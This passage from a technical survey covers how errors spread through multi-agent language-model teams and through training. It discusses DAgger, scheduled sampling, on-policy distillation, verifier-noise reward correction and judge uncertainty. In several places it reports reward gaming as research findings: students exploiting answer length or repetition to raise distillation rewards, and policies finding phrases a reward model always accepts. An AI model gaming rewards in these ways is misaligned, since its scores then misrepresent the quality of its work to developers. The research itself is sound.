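Planting an error gives researchers the control group they otherwise lack, because they can run the same team of agents on the same question with and without it. Yu, Lu and colleagues did this in *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026), using three Qwen models and six team structures on questions that require facts from several documents. When every agent that read the shared input received the same factual error, average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent received it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. Extra agents therefore protect against a local mistake much better than against one they all share. A panel of judges with common blind spots has the same limitation.

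Whether an error grows along a chain of agents depends partly on what each agent is asked to do with the text it receives. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) put an error into the first agent's instructions, and the share of agents that adopted it rose step by step. In *Hallucination Cascade* (2026), each agent instead refined the previous agent's answer. Over chains of three agents, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 to 0.272, with small losses in factual consistency and quality. An agent has good reason to follow its instructions, but an agent asked to improve a draft has reason to look for mistakes. The studies also used different measures, so the agents' roles may not fully explain the contrast.

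Yu and colleagues also tested whether measurements of single hand-offs can predict what happens in the whole team. They had a language model rate how much the planted error changed each agent's input and output. From these ratings they estimated a matrix M for each agent, which converts a change in its input into a change in its output, and a matrix A, which converts changes in earlier outputs into a change in the next input. For a chain of three agents, the predicted change in the final output is

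y = M₃A₃M₂A₂M₁z

where z is the change in the first agent's input. If each agent halved the change and passed it on in full, an eighth of it would remain at the end.

On new questions, the predictions ranked the test conditions well by how far the error spread, with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.85. A model that mapped the first input directly to the final output reached only 0.36 to 0.58. The size of the change was much harder to predict, with an average prediction error of 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for the direct model. The ratings measure changes in content, which do not always make the final answer wrong.

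The method was more useful for finding a faulty agent. When the researchers disabled one agent's function, the agent whose behaviour changed most was the disabled one in only 43% of cases, because agents further along also changed. Subtracting the change that each agent had inherited from earlier agents raised this to 77%. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a smaller gain. It uses the likely correctness of earlier agents to estimate the chance that each agent is wrong. Tracking this risk over several steps improved AUROC by 0.03 in sequential teams.

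These methods rely on a record of which agent passed what to whom. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools with defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they must treat each other as long-lived peers with their own goals. Measurements from fixed workflows may therefore underestimate the problems in less structured teams.

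## Trials of remedies

Some remedies change the histories a model trains on, some change the reward that training computes from a verdict, and others let the upstream component report its uncertainty with its findings.

### Labels for the learner's own states

DAgger, the algorithm behind the linear bound, lets the learner make mistakes and then asks an expert what to do about them. Ross and colleagues describe this loop:

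1. Record the expert doing the task and train a first policy to copy its actions.
2. Let the policy do the task by itself and record every state it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done in each of those states.
4. Add the labelled states to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Repeat from step 2, then keep the policy that does best in separate trials.

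A poor early policy can spend most of its time in states that a better one would never reach. To avoid this, the expert can take over at randomly chosen steps, and do so less often each round.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space. A person supplied the correct steering for each image. Plain imitation did not improve with more laps of data, because the laps were nearly identical and did not show how to recover from a mistake. DAgger collected about 1,000 images per round, and after 15 rounds its policy never fell off the track.

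In Super Mario Bros., the policy trained only on the expert's recordings often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the recordings contained no jumps from a standstill. DAgger's early policies got stuck too, but the expert then labelled those positions, and later policies learned to get free.

A third test, on handwriting, measures the mismatch more directly. The model reads a word letter by letter, using the previous letter as a clue. It identified 82% of letters without the clue, 83.6% after training with the correct previous letter, and 85.5% after DAgger training with its own guesses. Training on its own guesses therefore more than doubled the improvement from the clue.

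The handwriting test needed no extra labels, because the right letter stays the same whatever the model guessed for earlier letters. The games needed an expert that could label any state, which for Mario was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. Most writing tasks have no such program, so a person would have to decide how to continue thousands of faulty drafts.

### Mixing true and predicted tokens

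Bengio and colleagues' scheduled sampling needs no expert because it reuses the original text as the target. At each token in a training text, the model receives the true previous token with probability ε and otherwise receives one it generated itself. Training starts with ε at 1, which is ordinary teacher forcing, and lowers it as the model improves.

They tested the method on image captions, using two scores for overlap with captions that people had written:

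| Previous word during training | BLEU-4 | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| Always the true word | 28.8 | 89.5 |
| Scheduled sampling | 30.6 | 92.1 |
| Same schedule, with random words | 29.2 | 90.9 |
| Always the model's own word | 11.2 | 49.7 |

Feeding in random words produced about half of the improvement in CIDEr and less than a quarter of the improvement in BLEU-4, so some of the benefit came from disturbing the input rather than from showing the model its own mistakes. On sentence parsing, scheduled sampling raised the score from 86.5 to 88.1, but with only 40,000 training sentences, Bengio and colleagues could not tell whether it had reduced the mismatch or just overfitting. Training took about as long as before because their recurrent network already processed tokens one at a time. Scheduled sampling would slow the training of a network that processes all positions at once.

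The method has a flaw that more data cannot fix. Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, proved that its objective is inconsistent, meaning that even a perfectly flexible model with unlimited data would learn the wrong probabilities. He analysed sequences of two symbols. As an example, suppose the training texts are "New York" and "Los Angeles", equally often, and the model has already learned to start with either word half the time. When the text is "New York" and the coin replaces "New" with the model's own "Los", the target is still "York". The best prediction under this training is

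Q(second | first) = ε × P(second | first) + (1 − ε) × P(second)

where P is the true distribution. With ε at 0.5, the model learns to follow "Los" with "York" 25% of the time. With ε at 0, it does so 50% of the time, because it has learned to ignore the first word altogether. Teacher forcing would have given the right answer, 0%.

The retriever of Hu and Ji suffered from the same fault when it trained on its own wrong picks.

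Huszár suspected that scheduled sampling did well on captions because training stopped before reaching the objective's optimum. He also suggested that poor generated text comes from maximum-likelihood training, which penalises a model for missing anything that people write. A limited model therefore spreads its probability widely and sometimes produces text that nobody would write. Reversing the comparison would penalise the model for producing text that people are unlikely to write. Huszár considered this impractical because nobody can compute the true probability of a text, but in distillation a teacher model supplies a probability for any text.

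### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation applies DAgger's idea to language models, with the teacher as the expert. The student writes an answer y to a prompt x, and the teacher gives its own next-token probabilities at every position in that answer. Training then minimises

L = average over x, and over y written by the student, of (1/n) Σₜ D(p_T(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ p_S(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁))

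where n is the length of the answer, p_T and p_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities, and D measures the difference between them. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, tried several choices of D, including the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence in both directions, and found that the best choice depended on the task. They could also mix in a share of fixed training texts, and they started from students that had already had some training, so that the teacher had reasonable text to respond to.

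Their students had between 77 million and 800 million parameters, and the teacher had about 3 billion. Averaged over the student sizes, on-policy distillation improved the students 2.1 times as much as the older distillation methods did on summarisation, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on arithmetic. Another early method, MiniLLM, used the reverse KL divergence, which Song and Zheng describe as a way to stop the student spreading its probability over everything the teacher might write.

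Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) uses a simple version of the reverse KL objective. The student writes an answer, and the teacher reads it in a single pass. Each token then earns the reward

log p_T(token) − log p_S(token)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.4 and the teacher gave it 0.1, the reward is −1.39. If the teacher gave it 0.6, the reward is +0.41. A reinforcement learning algorithm then updates the student using only the immediate reward for each token. Grading against an answer key, by contrast, produces one verdict for the whole solution and does not show where the mistake is.

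The company compared its results with figures from the technical report on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. AIME'24 consists of 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, and GPQA-Diamond tests science knowledge.

| Training of the Qwen3 student | AIME'24 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
| Followed by reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
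| Followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave the better result with a tenth of the computing, provided that a suitable teacher already existed. In its replication, Thinking Machines Lab raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 60% to 70% on AIME'24 in about 150 training steps. It estimated that plain imitation would need 9 to 30 times as much computing to reach the same score, depending on whether the teacher's texts already existed. That estimate extends a trend line to two million prompts, five times as many as the company had used.

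The method then spread quickly. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5 and Qwen3 among the models whose developers report using it or a close variant. In July 2026, LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* announced that the Miles training framework supported the method, either alone or combined with rewards from GRPO. In a first experiment, a student model learned its teacher's shorter reasoning style and maintained its performance without any task reward.

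### Text the teacher would not have written

The student now trains on its own histories, but the teacher has to predict from text it did not generate, so the mismatch has moved from the student to the teacher.

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking When It Strays*, call this reversed exposure bias. They measured the probabilities that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student and two larger teachers gave to the tokens in a text. The student consistently gave higher probabilities to the tokens in its own text than the teachers did. As the texts grew longer, each teacher's predictions after student text also moved further from its predictions after its own text.

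Neither measurement proves that the teacher's guidance was bad. On a student's own text, the average of log p_S − log p_T is the reverse KL divergence, which is never negative. Any student that differs from its teacher will therefore be more confident than the teacher on average, even if the student is the better model. Two good solutions to the same problem can also lead to quite different next words by the hundredth line.

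In experiments by Fu and colleagues, a student sometimes got stuck repeating itself. Once a phrase has appeared several times, the most likely continuation is the same phrase again, so the teacher gave the repeated tokens a high probability and training did not discourage them. Thinking Machines Lab had called the reverse KL reward "unhackable" because a low divergence always means behaviour to which the teacher gives a high probability, but after garbled text that behaviour may be more garbled text. The company's own illustration contains a milder case, in which the teacher penalised the phrases that led a student astray but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable by then.

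Fu and colleagues describe two further problems. Most sampled tokens received a negative reward, so the few positively rewarded tokens, including filler words, had a large influence. The student and teacher also split some text into different tokens. For example, when the student wrote the marker that opens its reasoning, the teacher could give the first token a low probability merely because it would have split the marker differently.

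The remedy has three parts. At each position, training compares the student and teacher over the teacher's K most likely tokens, instead of only the token the student wrote. The student generates its answers without very improbable tokens, which keeps the text closer to what the teacher can handle. Training also ignores special markers that cause problems. The table gives the average over five mathematics benchmarks for a 7-billion-parameter student.

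| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 28.2 |
| Standard on-policy distillation | 36.4 |
| Standard, ignoring special markers | 40.7 |
| Comparison over K tokens | 41.7 |
| Comparison over K tokens, ignoring special markers | 41.5 |
| Teacher | 56.0 |

Ignoring the special markers accounted for 4.3 points of the 5.3-point improvement, so most of the problem in this test was a technical fault rather than unreliable guidance. When the student also trained on household tasks in a text-based game, the new comparison raised the mathematics average from 34.8 to 41.7. But two variants that compared slightly different sets of tokens, and had worked well on mathematics alone, reduced the average to 28.4 and 26.9, about where the student had started. The remedy can evidently be fragile. In the mathematics test, the student also remained more than 14 points below its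 teacher.

### Going back to the last good step

Wang and colleagues try to keep the student's mistakes in the training data without asking the teacher to continue from them:

1. The student writes a solution step by step. The teacher scores each step by the average probability it gives to the tokens, using a geometric mean.
2. Writing continues as long as the score stays above a threshold. The threshold is lower where the teacher itself is unsure, because several next steps may then be reasonable.
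3. When a step falls below the threshold, the program looks back for the sharpest drop in score that followed an acceptable step. The teacher continues from the point just before that drop.
4. The training text consists of the student's faulty attempt, a linking word such as "However", and the teacher's continuation.

The student then learns from these texts by ordinary next-token prediction. The texts resemble the false starts in Ye and colleagues' pretraining experiment, except that the mistakes are the student's own.

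With a 32-billion-parameter teacher, the method averaged 66.6% over several mathematics tests, compared with 52.8% for imitation of the teacher's solutions and 59.4% for the best rival method, in which the teacher replaces doubtful steps as soon as they appear. With a stronger teacher, the lead over that rival shrank to 2.5 points. Accuracy on AIME'24 fell from 34.2% to 30.8% without the return to an earlier step, and to 32.1% without the faulty attempts in the training text. These drops are small for a test of 30 problems with eight attempts at each, but both changes also lowered scores on the two other benchmarks in that comparison.

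Wang and colleagues also compared their method with the K-token version of on-policy distillation, using a smaller student.

| Training of a 1.7-billion-parameter student | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the teacher's solutions | 18.8% | 21.3% | 69.0% |
| On-policy distillation over K tokens | 32.9% | 30.4% | 79.2% |
| Going back to the last good step | 33.8% | 31.7% | 79.0% |

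The last two methods perform about equally well, and both do much better than imitation. If the teacher's unreliability were a serious problem here, the method designed to avoid it should have clearly outperformed the other. That method's practical advantages are that it needs less memory and works with a teacher that uses different tokens.

### Students that mostly fail

The objection should matter most when the student's text is usually wrong. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting or Continuing?*, trained a Qwen3 student on 904 problems chosen because it often failed them. The student's divergence from the teacher fell throughout training, but its accuracy on AIME'24 did not improve in any configuration and usually fell. They suggest that after a wrong step, the teacher's probabilities describe how to carry on from the mistake, so a student that matches them learns to continue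 the mistake.

The evidence for a decline is weaker than the headline result, in which all eight configurations declined (p = 0.0078), suggests. One of the eight had no teacher, and another imitated reference solutions. Five closely matched configurations all did worse, which gives a p-value of 0.063. Those five shared a student, a set of training problems and a 30-problem test, so they are not independent trials. The unmodified student scored 46.7%, 40.0% and 40.0% on three tries, and three repeats of one training configuration changed accuracy by −6.7, −20.0 and 0 points.

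The same software raised a weaker student's score from 43.6% to 48.2% on 1,319 school mathematics problems, so a general software fault is an unlikely explanation. But the student, its teacher and the problems all differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of wrong histories. A direct test would train one student on two sets of equally hard problems, one with mostly correct partial solutions and the other with mostly wrong ones.

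*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation* (the 2026 study of its mechanism) found that student and teacher need compatible ways of reasoning, and that the teacher must offer abilities the student has not already met in training, not just a higher test score. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that students also exploit the length of their answers. When rewards for single tokens are added up and most are negative, an answer can score better by stopping early. In other cases, padding the answer raises its score. Capping extreme rewards or compressing their scale reduced the problem.

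### Correcting for known error rates

Where the signal is a verdict, developers can leave the training data alone and adjust the reward. As shown earlier, a verifier with random errors gives an answer with true reward r\* an average reward of FPR + J × r\*. Solving for r\* gives the corrected reward

r̂ = (r̃ − FPR) / J

The corrected reward averages 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For example, with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, J is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. An accepted answer then gets a reward of 0.7/0.6 ≈ 1.17, and a rejected one gets −0.3/0.6 = −0.5. A right answer therefore averages 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 1, and a wrong one averages 0.3 × 1.17 − 0.7 × 0.5 ≈ 0.

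The correction removes the bias but multiplies the variance by 1/J², because it divides by J. For a wrong answer, the variance is FPR × (1 − FPR)/J², which is 0.58 in this example. If the TPR is 0.55 and the FPR is 0.45, then J is 0.1, an accepted answer earns 5.5, a rejected one earns −4.5, and the variance is about 25. Estimating the average reward of wrong answers to within a standard error of 0.1 takes 58 verdicts in the first case and 2,475 in the second.

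In group-based training, much of the correction cancels because the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward, which removes the FPR and leaves only the division by J. If the algorithm also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, as GRPO normally does, J cancels too and the correction has no effect. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore tested two versions, one that omits the division by the standard deviation and one that divides by an estimate of what the standard deviation would be without the verifier's errors.

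The table gives results for the first version. In the upper rows, the researchers flipped correct rewards at random, so they knew the error rates. In the lower rows, reward models supplied the rewards.

| Model and task | Source of rewards | J | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | Random flips | 0.3 | 62.2% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | Random flips | 0.1 | 48.4% | 56.3% |
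| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | Random flips | 0.7 | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | Random flips | 0.3 | 24.9% | 31.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | AceMath-7B-RM | 0.59 | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | AceMath-7B-RM | 0.59 | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, programming | RM-Mistral-7B | 0.24 | 9.0% | 10.5% |

The gains are consistent, but better rewards may not explain them. In this version, the correction multiplies the reward's part of each update by 1/J and changes nothing else. It scales signal and noise equally, so a verdict carries no more information than before. A developer could get the same update by raising the learning rate and weakening the penalty for departing from the original model in proportion. The third row supports this reading, because the corrected run beat the 65.7% that the same model reached with error-free rewards, which removing noise alone cannot do. El Mansouri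 and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as a regulariser, but larger updates are a simpler explanation. A comparison with a retuned run on error-free rewards would test it.

One of their control runs also gives a rough idea of how much results vary by chance. For ordinary GRPO, they tried the corrected reward without adjusting the standard deviation, which by their algebra leaves every update unchanged. Accuracy still went from 76.5% to 72.8% with one reward model and from 72.4% to 73.1% with another. Chance or software details must account for these differences, and the 3.7-point drop is larger than several of the reported gains. With the adjusted standard deviation, accuracy was 79.1% and 75.2%, respectively.

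To estimate a reward model's error rates, El Mansouri and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training problems and altered half of the correct answers to make them wrong. For GSM8K, this gives about 1,500 labelled examples, enough that the estimate of J should be within about a quarter of the true value. An error of this size matters little because it only changes the size of the updates. Systematic errors matter more. If a policy has found a phrase that the reward model always accepts, the correction still raises the reward for those answers as it does for any accepted answer, from 1 to 1.67 at AceMath-7B-RM's measured error rates.

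### Passing on uncertainty

A pass-or-fail verdict discards the judge's information about how reliable that verdict is. Suppose that a judge can distinguish three types of answer, which are right 90%, 55% and 45% of the time. If it accepts every answer that is more likely right than wrong, the first two types earn 1 and the third earns 0. Training then rewards the first two types equally and gives the second and third opposite rewards, although they are almost equally accurate. If the reward is instead the judge's probability that the answer is right, the three types earn 0.9, 0.55 and 0.45, and the average reward equals the share of right answers.

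This holds only while the judge stays calibrated on the policy's current output, and Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge did not stay calibrated on harder problems. A developer who uses probabilities as rewards therefore has to keep checking them against answers known to be right or wrong.

An upstream component can also pass on several candidates, as in the sampling method of Finkel and colleagues. The downstream model must then run once for each sample, which adds computation. The method also depends on the upstream model having low confidence when it is wrong. If a tagger gives a wrong tag a probability of 99%, nearly every sample will contain it.

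The K-token comparison in on-policy distillation also gives the student a richer signal, because it provides the teacher's probabilities for many tokens instead of a score for one. Fu and colleagues tested this change alone on AIME'24, with 32 attempts at each problem. It helped only when the student avoided very improbable tokens, raising accuracy from 21.6% to 23.6%. Without that restriction, it lowered accuracy from 20.4% to 17.7%.

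Wang and colleagues used the teacher's uncertainty differently, to set their threshold. When they used a fixed threshold instead, accuracy fell by 1.7 points on AIME'24, 2.5 on AIME'25 and 1.6 on MATH.

A scorer can also abstain when it is unsure. Suppose a judge classifies 80% of right answers and 80% of wrong answers correctly, so that J is 0.6, but is only guessing on 30% of each. Abstaining on those removes verdicts that contain only noise, so the judge classifies 93% of the remaining answers correctly and J rises to 0.86. The variance of the corrected reward for a wrong answer then falls from 0.44 to 0.09.

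Abstention can cause two problems in training. The discarded answers will often come from the hardest problems, so the policy gets the least training where it needs it most. The policy may also learn to write obscurely, because a wrong answer goes unpenalized when the judge abstains. Sending doubtful cases to a better scorer, as in the Gemini filter of Kramár and colleagues, avoids both problems but is more expensive.

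### Matching remedies to errors

Most trials tested a remedy against only one kind of error, so several entries in the table are inferences from how the remedy works. The last three rows cover remedies from earlier experiments.

| Remedy | Random error | Drift | Exploitable error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | Teaches the learner how far to trust its earlier output | Its main use, if an expert can label every state reached | No protection if the expert errs systematically |
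| Scheduled sampling | Helps if the target does not depend on the history | Partial, and harmful if it makes the target wrong | No protection |
| On-policy distillation | Repeated queries can average out a teacher's slips | Covers the student's histories but can mislead the teacher | Can reward repetition or changes in length |
| Going back to the last good step | Little effect expected | Returns the teacher to text it can continue | Untested |
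| Reward correction | Restores the average reward but not the lost information | Needs new estimates as error rates change | Can make it worse |
| Probabilities, candidates or abstention | Helps if the stated uncertainty is accurate | Helps only while calibration lasts | Helps only if the scorer is unsure about the exploit |
| Added noise or jackknifing | Makes training inputs about as unreliable as those in use | Helps if the errors in use are of the same kind | No protection |
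| Reinforcement learning for self-correction | Depends on the verifier | Gives practice on the model's current mistakes | Depends on the verifier |
| Audits or rubric dropout | Audits correct the verdicts they cover | Audits can follow the current policy | Audits can remove it, and dropout slows it |
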